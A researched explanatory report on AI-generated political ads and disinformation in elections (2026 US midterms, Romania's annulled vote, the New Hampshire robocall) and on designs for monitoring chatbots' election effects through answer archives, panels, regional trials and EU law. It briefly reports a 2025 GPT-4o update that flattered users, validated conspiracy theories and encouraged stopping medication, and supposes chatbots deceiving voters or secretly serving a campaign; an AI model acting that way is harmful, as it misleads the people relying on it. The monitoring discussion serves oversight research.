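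The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, produced the most complete count of AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterms. The group followed news reports, searched for ads with an AI disclaimer and had student coders flag suspicious visuals, as its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains. It published its first total in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026). NDTV's *AI-Generated Political Ads Flood US Midterms, Raising Deepfake Concerns* (2026) gives the October figures, and CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* gives the last count before the vote.

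| Time of count | AI-generated ads identified | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million |
| Early September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| October 2026 | 220 | More than $137 million |
| Last weekend before the vote | Close to 300 | More than $187 million |

For the whole 2024 cycle, the group had identified less than $50,000. All these figures are minimums. No federal rule requires an AI disclaimer, and 69% of the ads in the September count didn't have one. Some of the growth during 2026 could also come from coders getting better at spotting AI, though probably not most of it.

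The $187 million total combines very different uses of AI, so it does not measure spending on deception. In Salon's *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads* (2026), the Wesleyan researchers describe a deepfake of a Louisiana Senate candidate driving a school bus full of undocumented immigrants, but also ads that only touched up real images.

Two of the best-known ads attacked Democratic Senate candidates with scenes that never happened. One showed Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11." The Straits Times' *AI political ads warp reality ahead of US midterms* describes the other, in which James Talarico of Texas wrote in a Bible with crayons and called himself "a Christian who hates Christianity."

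AI ads were still a small part of the campaign. Political advertisers had spent almost $3 billion by August 9, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026), so the ads in the September count made up less than 3% of the total. The group's *2026 Elections* (2026) reports that advertisers supporting Republicans in Senate races spent $267 million between September 28 and October 11, more than the group traced to AI ads in the whole cycle. The political action committee behind the El-Sayed video reported spending just over $92,000 against him.

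Spending can understate an ad's reach, however. Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, posted the Bible video on X, and news organizations around the world then described it to their readers for free.

### Why a candidate's win does not settle the question

El-Sayed and Talarico both won. In New York, Republican Bruce Blakeman lost the race for governor after his campaign released an AI ad that showed the incumbent promoting a "political delusion pill." These results alone do not establish that the ads had no effect.

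But a win shows only that the ads did not do enough damage to defeat the candidate. Suppose she wins by 4 points. Without the ads, she might have won by 5, in which case the ads reduced her margin by a point and could have decided a closer race. Or she might have won by only 3, if the ads annoyed people and gained her votes. The official result is 4 points either way, so it doesn't show what would have happened without the ads.

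Comparing races with and without AI ads doesn't reliably show whether the ads gained votes. More than 90% of the spending on AI ads supported Republicans, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), and Republicans had a bad year. AI ads would therefore tend to appear in losing campaigns even if every ad had gained votes. Campaigns also choose where to advertise, and a candidate already behind may be more willing to try something outrageous.

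In May, The Express Tribune (2026) reported that the ads appeared effective to political strategists and experts. After the election, strategists told NHPR that the ads had not been pivotal, partly because many were too absurd to believe. Neither judgment was based on comparing voters who had seen the ads with similar voters who hadn't. The later judgment is more plausible because experiments have usually found that political advertising has small effects, but the election did not test it.

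A voter in Dallas told NHPR that he remembered thinking an AI ad was clearly fake but couldn't recall any details. The ad probably didn't change his view of a candidate, but it might have made him more suspicious of the next video he saw, an effect that wouldn't show up in vote totals. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, worries about this kind of suspicion in The Straits Times.

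### Foreign campaigns and a quiet election day

US intelligence agencies found that Russia, Iran and other countries had tried to influence voters in 2026, but that their efforts appeared minimal overall, CNA reports. The expected surge in foreign activity around election day did not happen, and there was no sign that anyone had hacked voting systems or altered the count.

Private companies came to similar conclusions about reach. Graphika, which analyzes social networks, found that three groups of China-linked accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles. Alethea, a threat-intelligence company, tracked a Russian state-backed operation called Doppelgänger. According to CNA, the operation ran at least 50 fake accounts on X in early October, and more than 1,000 bots helped spread its roughly 150,000 posts. The operation targeted Israeli and French elections as well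 as the midterms, so the number of posts is weak evidence of how much material American voters saw.

These findings depend on what investigators could detect and share. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (2026), James Lindsay writes that the Trump administration had scaled back efforts against foreign disinformation. Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026) quotes a CNN report that the channels for warning election officials were at their weakest since 2016. Intelligence officials were still tracking the campaigns, so the cuts may have reduced warnings to local officials more than they reduced detection. DiMolfetta's *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (2026) found that cooperation with companies had also weakened.

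A fuller official account could take a long time to appear. The intelligence agencies finished their classified assessment of the 2024 election in 2025, and its main findings reached the press in September 2026. *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said there was no evidence that any foreign adversary had successfully interfered. Even a published assessment may not address the effect on votes. In their January 2017 report on Russian activity in the 2016 election, the agencies stated that they had not assessed its effect on the outcome.

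The midterms also provided a small test of how a rumor about the count turns into a crisis. A problem with ballot scanners in Westchester County, New York, lasted much of election day, and some right-wing commentators called it a sign of fraud. Neither candidate in the affected congressional district repeated the rumor, and NPR's *Tens of millions cast ballots for midterms despite worries of Trump's interference* (2026) reports that both told voters not to be deterred.

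The same thing happened nationally. Trump accepted the results, and fraud claims dwindled, according to The Standard's *US pro-Trump election deniers crash against 'blue tsunami'* (2026). The University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public concluded that rumors had not grown into a coherent story because no political elite championed them. Other analysts pointed to the size of the Democratic victory. David Becker, who runs a nonprofit that works with election officials, doubts that explanation because fraud claims had persisted after large defeats in the past. Whichever explanation is right, the calm of November 2026 is weak evidence about how AI-generated rumors would spread after a close election that the loser refused to concede.

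### Romania's annulled presidential election

On November 24, 2024, the far-right candidate Călin Georgescu won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 23% of the vote. Most polls had put him in single digits, and he had declared no campaign spending. Ten days after the vote, the sitting president declassified documents from the intelligence services and the interior ministry.

The documents described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in the two weeks before the vote, and payments of about $381,000 from one TikTok user to accounts that promoted Georgescu. In a separate campaign, paid influencers listed the qualities of a good president without naming anyone, and comments under their videos supplied Georgescu's name. Nothing in the script for one of those videos would have justified blocking it in an output check.

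On December 6, two days before the runoff, the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election in Decision No. 32. The judges held that the campaign had distorted the vote and denied candidates an equal chance. They cited the nontransparent use of digital technologies and AI, and funding from undeclared sources.

The documents contained substantial evidence of coordinated promotion but were less clear about who was behind it. They compared the methods to those of a state actor and described Russian influence operations in general, but contained no proof that Russia had directed the accounts. TikTok reported removing networks of fake accounts that promoted Georgescu, but did not confirm the figure of 25,000. Later in December, the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that tax officials had traced the money for the influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, which had its own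 candidate. The party denied paying to promote Georgescu. In September 2025, Romania's prosecutor general blamed Russia for a wider online campaign when he announced criminal charges against Georgescu, who denies wrongdoing.

The role of AI was even less clear. The court mentioned AI, but the declassified documents mainly described accounts, payments and influencers, and gave no count of AI-generated posts.

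Neither the court nor the documents gave an estimate of how many votes the promotion changed. Georgescu officially received about 2.12 million votes, around 350,000 more than the candidate in third place. If the people the promotion won over would otherwise have stayed home, they would have had to make up about a sixth of his voters for it to have put him in the runoff. Fewer would have been enough if they would otherwise have voted for his closest rivals. A far smaller effect could have changed who faced him, because only 2,740 votes separated second place from third.

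Romania's election law allows the court to annul an election for fraud that could change who wins or who reaches the runoff. This is close to a but-for test, and applying it would have required a calculation like this. The judges relied instead on their general constitutional duty to oversee the procedure for electing a president. They asked whether the campaign had been lawful and fair, and they treated serious violations as enough to annul the election, without finding that the violations had changed the result.

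That standard is defensible. Nobody could have measured the effect of a TikTok campaign in the 12 days between the vote and the ruling, so a court that insisted on proof of changed votes could almost never act against covert promotion. A campaign can also be unfair even if it fails. But the standard has no obvious lower limit, since some undeclared spending or coordinated posting probably occurs in most national elections.

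The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, issued a report on such annulments in January 2025. It recommended that courts annul an election only in exceptional circumstances, when irregularities may have affected the outcome, and that they not rely on classified intelligence alone. This standard is easier to meet than proving that the irregularities changed the outcome, but a court would still have to explain how the promotion could have reached and persuaded enough people.

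### The New Hampshire robocall

The calls that used a synthetic version of Joe Biden's voice before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024 are much easier to trace. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted arranging them. They all carried the same deceptive message, and investigators could follow them through phone companies' records. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* says they reached up to 20,000 voters, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues estimate 25,000.

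The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million because the calls displayed a false caller ID. In 2025 a jury acquitted him of state charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. Neither case required proof of how many people had stayed home. The Brennan Center's *Gauging the AI Threat to Free and Fair Elections* discusses the calls alongside deepfakes in India and elsewhere, and notes that researchers have found no direct, quantifiable effect of such incidents on election outcomes.

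If 20,000 people each received a call and all of them obeyed it, the calls would have prevented at most 20,000 votes. Biden won the primary by more than 50,000 votes, so the calls could not have changed the winner.

Researchers could narrow the range further, because official records show who voted. With access to the call records, they could compare the 20,000 people called with 20,000 similar voters who weren't. If about half of them normally vote, the comparison would usually detect a fall in turnout of 1.4 percentage points, or 280 of the people called. Kramer did not choose the recipients at random, so the reliability of the result would depend on how closely the two groups matched.

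In the New Hampshire case, it is known who acted but not what effect they had. Romania's court imposed the most drastic remedy available while it was still unclear who had acted and what the effect was.

### The dispute over the wider record

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that fears about generative AI and elections go beyond the evidence. They say most voters have long-standing loyalties and are hard to reach and harder to persuade. They cite a review of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on whom people chose in US general elections. They also cite an experiment that removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and detected no effect on polarization or on how legitimate people thought the election was.

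They then review how much AI content investigators found around the elections of 2023 and 2024:

| Where | What investigators examined | AI-generated content found |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | Fewer than two dozen |
| UK | Viral disinformation and deepfakes | 16 confirmed AI cases |
| US | Election misinformation tracked by the News Literacy Project | About 6% |
| Bangladesh | Content checked by professional fact-checkers | 1.9% deepfakes |
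| Meta's platforms worldwide | Fact-checked misinformation around elections | Under 1% |

Simon and Altay admit that the data should be much better. But they argue that if AI had changed votes on a large scale, even poor data would show clearer traces of it, such as results that differed sharply from the polls. They conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections but not subtle ones.

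This is persuasive for very large effects, but polls routinely miss the final margin by a few points, so a one-point effect would be lost in the ordinary error. Even a sharp difference from the polls doesn't identify its cause. Georgescu's result in the first round of Romania's election differed sharply from the polls, and people still disagree about how much of the difference came from coordinated promotion, ordinary popularity or bad polling.

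One reply to Simon and Altay is that missing data cannot show that something is absent, and most of the percentages describe content that fact-checkers noticed and recognized as AI-generated. A reader raised this objection in a comment on AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, after Narayanan and Kapoor drew reassuring conclusions from a collection of known AI content. Such a collection would miss an AI-written text message with no visible flaws or a private conversation with a chatbot. Brennen and colleagues wanted their database to cover local races for a similar reason. Some researchers had suggested that AI would have more influence in those races, but journalists mostly reported deepfakes of national politicians.

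The objection is weaker against the Indian study, which started with widely shared messages rather than ones fact-checkers had already picked out. The objection also weakens alarming claims as much as reassuring ones, because missing data cannot show that AI did serious harm.

Other commentators accept that AI did not decide these elections but argue that it damages trust. Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* dismisses the idea that AI is close to swinging elections through mass persuasion, but warns of a steady loss of trust in institutions. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that election results "cannot capture this gradual loss." The Brennan Center goes further, writing that misuse of AI is already eroding trust in elections, but it does not measure the loss.

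Simon and Altay respond that trust in institutions had been declining for decades before generative AI, and that politicians have always found ways to deny embarrassing evidence. An incident from the 2024 campaign partly supports each side. After a claim spread that photographs of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris were fake, the Atlantic Council (2024) pointed out that thousands of people had seen the crowd and that journalists had taken their own pictures. The claim was possible partly because people had heard so much about AI fakes, but it was easy to disprove because there were so many witnesses. It would be much harder to prove that a recording of two officials alone in a counting room was real.

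### What would count against each view

The view that AI has had no large effect on national elections is the easiest to test. It would count against this view if otherwise similar voters saw very different amounts of AI content and then voted differently by several points. It would also count against it if a representative sample of what voters saw contained far more AI content than fact-checkers had found, and that content changed votes. A shift of a tenth of a point would not refute Simon and Altay, although it could decide a close race.

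Refuting the missing-data objection requires better data, which an uneventful election doesn't provide. If platforms and AI developers gave researchers complete records of exposure, and people who saw more AI content voted and thought much like those who saw less, the objection would lose most of its force. Anyone who still suspected an effect would have to explain how the records had missed it.

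If the claim about slow erosion is right, trust should fall faster among people, or in places, with more exposure to AI fakes and to claims that real evidence is fake. This should happen over several elections, among the supporters of both winners and losers. If a study precise enough to detect this difference found none, that would be strong evidence against the claim. The rebound in Americans' trust after the 2026 midterms is only weak evidence against it, because trust usually rises among the winning side.

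A decline in trust would not confirm that AI erodes it either, because the decline could have other causes. People who expect AI to erode trust should say how much they expect it to fall, and by when. Ordinary surveys would take decades to detect a loss of a tenth of a point a year, so almost no result could refute a claim that doesn't specify the size of the loss.

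## What population-level monitoring would require

Population-level monitoring means repeatedly measuring exposure and outcomes across a population to detect changes and trace their causes. Checking an individual output requires only its text, but monitoring also requires evidence about how many people saw the text, what they believed afterward, and what they would have believed without it. Better records of what voters saw would help settle the dispute over AI and elections, but nobody keeps complete ones.

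### A dated record of answers

Metaxa and Engler want researchers to put the same questions to AI systems every day or week and store the dated answers, because nobody can go back and question last month's chatbot. Google's AI Overviews also disappear when the user closes the page. If trust in the vote count falls in October, a researcher who starts work in December can't find out what chatbots were telling people about the count unless someone stored the answers at the time.

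Metaxa helped build a system that does this, called AI Watchman, described in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025). Every two weeks it asks models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues, and records which pages they refuse. Wikipedia articles rarely contain anything that a safety rule prohibits, so refusals can show which subjects a company treats as sensitive. In September 2025, GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the pages and GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%.

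Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing two pages about abortion, in the same week that Texas legislators passed a bill on abortion medication. The timing may be a coincidence. OpenAI had announced no policy change on abortion, and without the record, outsiders would probably not have known that anything had changed.

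Random variation makes such changes hard to confirm. When GPT-4.1 also began refusing more abortion pages, the researchers reran several prompts 100 times each. The model refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused the unrelated page "Skilled worker". It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular runs. Metaxa and Engler now recommend repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times. Detecting rare errors takes even more repetition. If a chatbot gives the wrong polling date in 5% of its answers, asking once has a 5% chance of revealing the error, and asking 20 times has a 64% chance.

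Repeating an encyclopedia is also very different from advising a voter. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to advice in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, questioning 12 models almost every day from July 23 to November 12, 2024. Some questions, such as how a candidate had voted before 2024, had answers that should stay the same throughout the campaign, while news could change the answers to others, such as who would win. If a model's answers to the first kind of question change, the developer has probably changed the model. The researchers found gradual drifts and sudden shifts, some of which matched announced updates and some of which had no known explanation.

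The study cost $33,482. It used 573 questions in 22 versions each, including versions that began with statements such as "I am a Democrat." Asking every version 20 times would have cost about $670,000 at the same prices. Asking only the plain version of each question 20 times would have cost about as much as the original study, but it wouldn't have shown how answers vary with what a user reveals. That variation matters more now that chatbots can use information from earlier conversations.

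A fixed list of questions will also miss new events. Joe Biden left the race on July 21, and the researchers added questions about Kamala Harris two days later. A rumor that starts on election day would need new questions within hours.

Both projects queried models through APIs, so their results may differ from what people see in the consumer products. Cen and colleagues explain that chatbots limited the number of questions and adapted to past chats, so testing them would have required new accounts every day. Developers could solve this by giving researchers test accounts with no memory. Metaxa and Engler also want legislators to protect researchers from lawsuits, because some social media companies have taken legal action against public-interest research.

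### Counts of users and repeated use

A record of answers contains no information about their audience, so researchers need counts from the companies that deliver the answers. Developers can already group similar conversations and count them without reading each one. Monitoring would require such counts every week, broken down by region and election topic, along with how often the same person came back.

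Repeat use matters because a million conversations could come from a million people asking once or 50,000 people asking 20 times each. Researchers concerned that regular use slowly hardens people's suspicions would need to study the second pattern. Search engines would have to count views of AI summaries separately, since many readers never chose to ask an AI anything.

These counts don't have to identify anyone. A company could add a random number between −20 and 20 to each count before releasing it. This would hardly change a count of 5,000 but would make a count of 20 useless. As with Anthropic's Clio, protecting small groups could hide local rumors, so researchers studying those rumors would need supervised access to more exact data.

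Outsiders also need a way to check the figures. Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée* reports that a European Commission representative acknowledged at a meeting in Paris in November 2026 that researchers would have to compare platforms' data with other sources, such as advertising registers and court documents. A representative survey could provide another check. If 4% of people said they had asked a particular chatbot about mail ballots but its developer's count implied 1%, the difference would need explaining.

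### Panels that link exposure to attitudes

A linked panel can show whether the people who used chatbots more were the same people whose trust fell. Separate usage counts and surveys can show only that both changes happened in the same month. Researchers would recruit a representative sample and ask the same people every month how much they trust the local and national vote counts and how warmly they feel towards each party. Participants would also consent to share a record of their AI use. One method is data donation, in which people download their chat history and give researchers a copy.

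Suppose a panel has 5,000 members and 15% of them discuss politics with a chatbot. Comparing those 750 people with the rest would usually detect a difference of about 5.5 percentage points or more in the share who trust the vote count. If people's answers correlate at 0.7 from one survey to the next, adjusting for earlier answers lowers that threshold to about 4 points.

Even a clear difference might not be an effect of the chatbot. Someone who hears a rumor on Monday may start to doubt the vote count, ask a chatbot about it on Tuesday and answer the survey on Friday. The records would show a conversation followed by a fall in trust, although the rumor caused both. More frequent surveys would help, but they can't eliminate the problem.

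Researchers could instead offer a random half of the panel a free chatbot subscription. If the offer raised political use by 20 percentage points, lowered trust by 1 point, and affected trust only through that use, trust would have fallen by about 5 points among the people it persuaded to use the chatbot for politics. With a panel of 5,000, researchers would usually detect the effect on those people only if it were about 14 points or larger, even after adjusting for earlier answers.

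Privacy is a serious objection to collecting chat histories, which can include medical problems, work documents and the names of people who never agreed to take part. A program on the participant's own device could pick out the election conversations, classify them and send only the categories and dates. The participant could inspect the results before sending them. Researchers could not reclassify the conversations if they later found a better method, but that seems acceptable for most purposes.

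People who think officials rig elections may be especially unwilling to share their conversations with a university. The panel would then underrepresent the people whose trust is most in question, and recruiting more of the same kind of volunteer would not fix this.

### Pooled reports from the public

Researchers can only test for problems they think of. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose letting anyone affected by an AI system report a bad experience. An administrator would pool the reports over time, look for patterns and act when a pattern met a stated condition. The administrator could be the developer, an organization that uses the system, or an outside body such as a regulator or nonprofit.

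The proposed model is the US system for reporting adverse events after vaccination. One report of heart inflammation proves little, because some people would have developed it anyway. If reports rise well above the expected number, officials investigate whether the vaccine is linked to the condition.

Something similar happened informally in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o and users complained online that it had begun to validate conspiracy theories and encourage people to stop taking medication. OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. The complaints worked because they were striking enough to spread on social media. A report that a chatbot had named the wrong document for voters in one county probably wouldn't spread that way, but ten such reports collected in one system would stand out.

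Reports are much less useful for detecting gradual changes in attitude. A voter whom officials turn away knows that something went wrong, but someone who has slowly become more suspicious may feel better informed. Activists could also file thousands of complaints to make a chatbot look biased. An administrator should therefore use reports to decide what to investigate. If each report included the conversation, researchers could repeat the question 20 times to see whether the problem was real.

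### Changing a setting region by region

None of these methods shows what people would have believed if the AI system had behaved differently. The most direct way to find out is to change the system for some people and not others. Randomizing whole regions also captures some of the influence people have on their friends and neighbors.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether its assistant should link to official results whenever someone asks about the vote count. The developer divides a country into 200 regions and turns the link on in 100 chosen at random. Researchers then ask 500 people in each region whether they trust the count.

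If all 100,000 answers were independent, the trial would usually detect a difference of 0.9 percentage points. But people in the same region tend to give similar answers. Suppose the within-region correlation is 0.01. For a yes-or-no question that about half of people answer yes, this means that the true level of trust varies between regions with a standard deviation of 5 points. The loss of information is given by the design effect:

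1 + (500 − 1) × 0.01 = 5.99

Dividing 100,000 by 5.99 gives about 16,700, so the trial provides as much information as 16,700 independent answers. The smallest difference it would usually detect is about 2.2 points. Interviewing more people in each region would hardly reduce that figure, because differences between regions are now the main source of error.

| Design | Smallest difference usually detected |
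|---|---|
| 200 regions, 500 people in each | 2.2 points |
| 200 regions, 1,000 people in each | 2.1 points |
| 400 regions, 250 people in each | 1.7 points |
| 200 regions, 500 people in each, plus an earlier survey of different people | 1.4 points |
| 200 regions, with the same 500 people in each surveyed before and after | 1.1 points |

The last two rows adjust for each region's initial level of trust. A region where 60% trusted the count before the change will probably still be above average afterward, so researchers can remove much of that difference from the comparison. The calculation assumes that regions' true levels of trust correlate at 0.9 between the two surveys. For the last row, it also assumes that individuals' answers within a region correlate at 0.7.

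An election between the two surveys could easily make the first assumption false. After the 2026 midterms, trust rose sharply among Democrats and fell among Republicans, so a region's earlier trust would have been a poor predictor of its later trust. Researchers could reduce the problem by pairing regions with similar voting histories and turning the link on in one region of each pair.

A developer could also introduce the link in stages, adding it in 50 randomly chosen regions each month until all 200 have it. Companies often release features gradually, so this would require little more than choosing the order at random and telling researchers the dates. At each stage, researchers would compare regions that have the link with regions that don't yet have it.

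The comparison group would have to exclude regions that already have the link. Suppose the link raises trust by one point a month for several months. A region that gets it in March gains a point that month, and so does a region that got it in January. Comparing those two gains would suggest that the link does nothing.

### The objection to experiments on voters

A regional trial changes what millions of people see without each person's consent. If a setting moved the vote by 0.1 percentage points among half of a country's 100 million voters, it would change 50,000 votes, and nobody could undo that after the election.

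Companies already change their products during campaigns, often for everyone at once and without measuring the political effects. Meta's 63 emergency changes to Facebook in 2020 are an example. Introducing such a change to users in random order makes its effects easier to measure, and need not expose anyone to a setting they would not have got anyway.

That defense applies only to a choice between settings that the developer would be willing to use everywhere, such as showing or omitting a link, so it doesn't justify making an assistant less accurate to see whether trust falls. An independent ethics board should approve the trial plan, exclude districts with close races and be able to stop the trial. The developer should publish the plan before the trial begins.

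Running the trial well before an election would be even safer but less informative, because a link that has no effect then could have a large effect in the week of a disputed count.

### What would stay invisible

Even the best design in the table can miss an effect of one percentage point, or a million people in a country with 100 million voters. Detecting a change of 0.1 points with the same method would take nearly 12 million respondents and about 23,000 regions, while the United States has only about 3,100 counties.

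Most respondents might never ask the assistant about politics, so the effect on those who do would have to be much larger than the average effect. If 15% ask and nobody else is affected, a 2.2-point change across the region requires a change of more than 14 points among that 15%. Surveying only these users would avoid this dilution but miss anyone they influenced.

As with regional trials of social media feeds, the comparison would miss any effect that reaches every region at once. The trial also tests one setting of an assistant that people in both groups may have used for years. If that use has already lowered trust everywhere, both groups will start from the same lower level, and the comparison won't show the earlier decline.

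Refusals to accept an election result are too rare to study with this kind of trial, because all 200 regions share the same losing presidential candidate. The trial can attribute a change in trust to a setting, but not to particular answers among the millions given, so a developer could learn that the link helps without learning how to score individual conversations.

### What EU law lets researchers demand

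The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives regulators and researchers legal powers to obtain some of this evidence. Article 34 of the DSA (*Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022) requires very large platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, and before they introduce features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include negative effects on civic discourse and elections (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

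Article 35 of the DSA requires companies to reduce the risks they find. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) covers how to do this for elections. These duties concern the effects of a whole service, so they address aggregate harm much more closely than checks on individual outputs do. Tech Policy Press' *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* notes that the DSA does not provide for rulings on individual posts.

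On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the first chatbot to receive that status, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. A service qualifies as very large if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function. The additional duties that come with the designation take effect by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

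It is unclear how much of ChatGPT this covers. Bruns (2026), reporting from a conference, writes that the DSA has no separate category for large AI services (*Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*). The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service," according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. In *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, Stan (2026) interprets the designation as a search engine to cover only the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information.

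In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) think ordinary chat could qualify as one of the "related systems" that Article 34 also covers. That would matter for elections because a chatbot can argue with a voter for 20 minutes without searching the web.

Researchers have two ways to request data under Article 40. One covers public information, such as posts and likes, which is of limited use for studying a chatbot because most conversations are private. The other gives approved researchers access to internal data, which can include individuals' exposure to content and the results of companies' own algorithm tests, Alliancy reports. Those results could be especially valuable because a company may already have compared two versions of its product on randomly chosen users. But companies usually run such tests to measure things like clicks and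 time spent, so researchers might still have to survey people about trust.

Researchers who want internal data from a company based in Ireland apply to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. According to Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, the regulator decides whether the researchers qualify and then sends the company a reasoned request. The company can ask for changes, and the dispute can go to mediation. If researchers applied only after noticing a problem in the last month of a campaign, the data would probably arrive too late to help.

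The regulator had not yet used this power when the law firm Matheson wrote its account in 2026. By September, Vermeulen and Lemoine had reported that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch was using approved access to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. The process has therefore begun to work for AI answers in at least one case.

The main enforcement example on data access is X, which the Commission fined €120 million in December 2025, partly for making public data too difficult for researchers to obtain. *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) reports that none of the applications to X that one academic project tracked had led to direct access. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to improve access, although an EU advisory board had judged it insufficient, and X then had six months to carry it out (The Brussels Times, *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but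 flags critical gaps in compliance*). ChatGPT's new duties haven't taken effect, so they can't be enforced yet.

The law also leaves the first risk assessment to the companies. The DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* finds the law's results sobering in recent elections in Romania, Germany and Poland. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* judges the platforms' election assessments partly by whether outsiders can measure how well the safeguards work. A company that reports adding labels to AI images would still need a comparison like the regional trial to show that the labels reduced a risk.

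Privacy law applies to the same data. When a company identifies a systemic risk, it will probably also have to assess the effects on data protection, according to *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) from the EDPB, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities. The EDPB adds that collecting no more personal data than necessary can itself help reduce systemic risks. That favors regional counts over a central archive of conversations.

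American researchers have much weaker legal support. Metaxa and Engler cite a Brennan Center review that found state proposals to address election misinformation from chatbots, but no enacted laws.

### How developers' own rules treat manipulation

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. Metaxa and Engler note that the code expects developers of large models to mitigate the potential for harmful manipulation, which could include using a model for propaganda. The code describes this risk as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behavior, targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. However, a developer can use laboratory experiments to assess a model's ability to manipulate people, without measuring anyone's trust in an election.

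Frontier safety frameworks are companies' own rules about which dangerous capabilities they will test for and when they will add safeguards, and they differ widely on persuasion. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework, in 2023, but dropped it from the April 2025 version and left political persuasion to its usage rules and misuse investigations. Google DeepMind added a harmful manipulation threshold in September 2025 for models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Anthropic left persuasion out of its October 2024 policy because it thought the capability was not well enough understood.

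Such a threshold can help a company decide whether to release an unusually manipulative model. It is less useful against effects that are too small to notice in a laboratory but add up across millions of conversations.

### Deciding in advance what to do

Monitoring reduces harm only if somebody acts on the results. A decision rule should specify an indicator to measure, a baseline for comparison, a trigger, a responsible body and the responses that body may use. The numbers in these examples are illustrative:

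| Indicator | Baseline | Trigger | Responsible body | Permitted response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong voting dates | Official calendar | One confirmed error | Developer | Correct the answer and notify users who received it |
| Refusals of election questions | Previous eight test runs | A 20-point rise that 20 repeats confirm | Independent research center | Publish the change and ask the developer to explain it |
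| Public complaints about one product | Usual weekly number per million users | Three times the usual number for two weeks | Nonprofit or regulator | Test the product and request usage counts |
| Trust in regions with a new setting | Trust in regions without it | A fall of 2 points that chance is unlikely to explain | Independent trial board | Reverse the setting |
| National trust in the count | Same stage of the previous election | A fall of 5 points | University survey center | Investigate possible causes |

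The appropriate response to a sign of harm depends on how well the evidence identifies a cause. Anyone can check an election date against the official calendar, so one wrong date is enough to justify a correction. A randomized trial that finds that a setting causes harm can justify reversing that setting. A national fall in trust has many possible causes, so it justifies an investigation but not restrictions on what AI systems may say.

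This last limit also answers part of the objection that monitoring could become state surveillance of opinion. A government that had rigged a count would have reason to call the resulting distrust a harm and blame it on a chatbot. Universities or other independent bodies should therefore hold the individual survey answers and chat records, and governments should receive only totals. These bodies can still come under political pressure, so they should release their methods and results to everyone at the same time.

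False alarms are unavoidable when researchers track many indicators. AI Watchman covers 52 topic categories and runs about 26 times a year, which makes 1,352 comparisons for one model. If each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be about 68 false alarms a year. Lowering the chance to 0.1% would reduce that to one or two, but it would make real changes harder to detect. In the basic regional trial, the smallest difference that could usually be detected would rise from 2.2 points to 3.2.

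A better approach is to use a sensitive trigger wherever a test is quick to repeat. Researchers can repeat a prompt 100 times in an afternoon, so a false alarm about refusals wastes little time. Repeating a survey of 100,000 people takes weeks, by which time the election may be over. A survey's trigger should therefore be stricter, and the responsible body should set it before anyone knows which party the result would help.

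No trigger in the table depends on people changing their minds about a candidate, because monitoring can measure how far opinions moved but not whether they should have. Someone who switches parties after reading an accurate account of a tax plan has been persuaded in the ordinary way. If a chatbot persuaded them by inventing a criminal conviction, or while secretly working for a campaign, the harm is the deception, which an investigator can establish without deciding which party deserved the vote.

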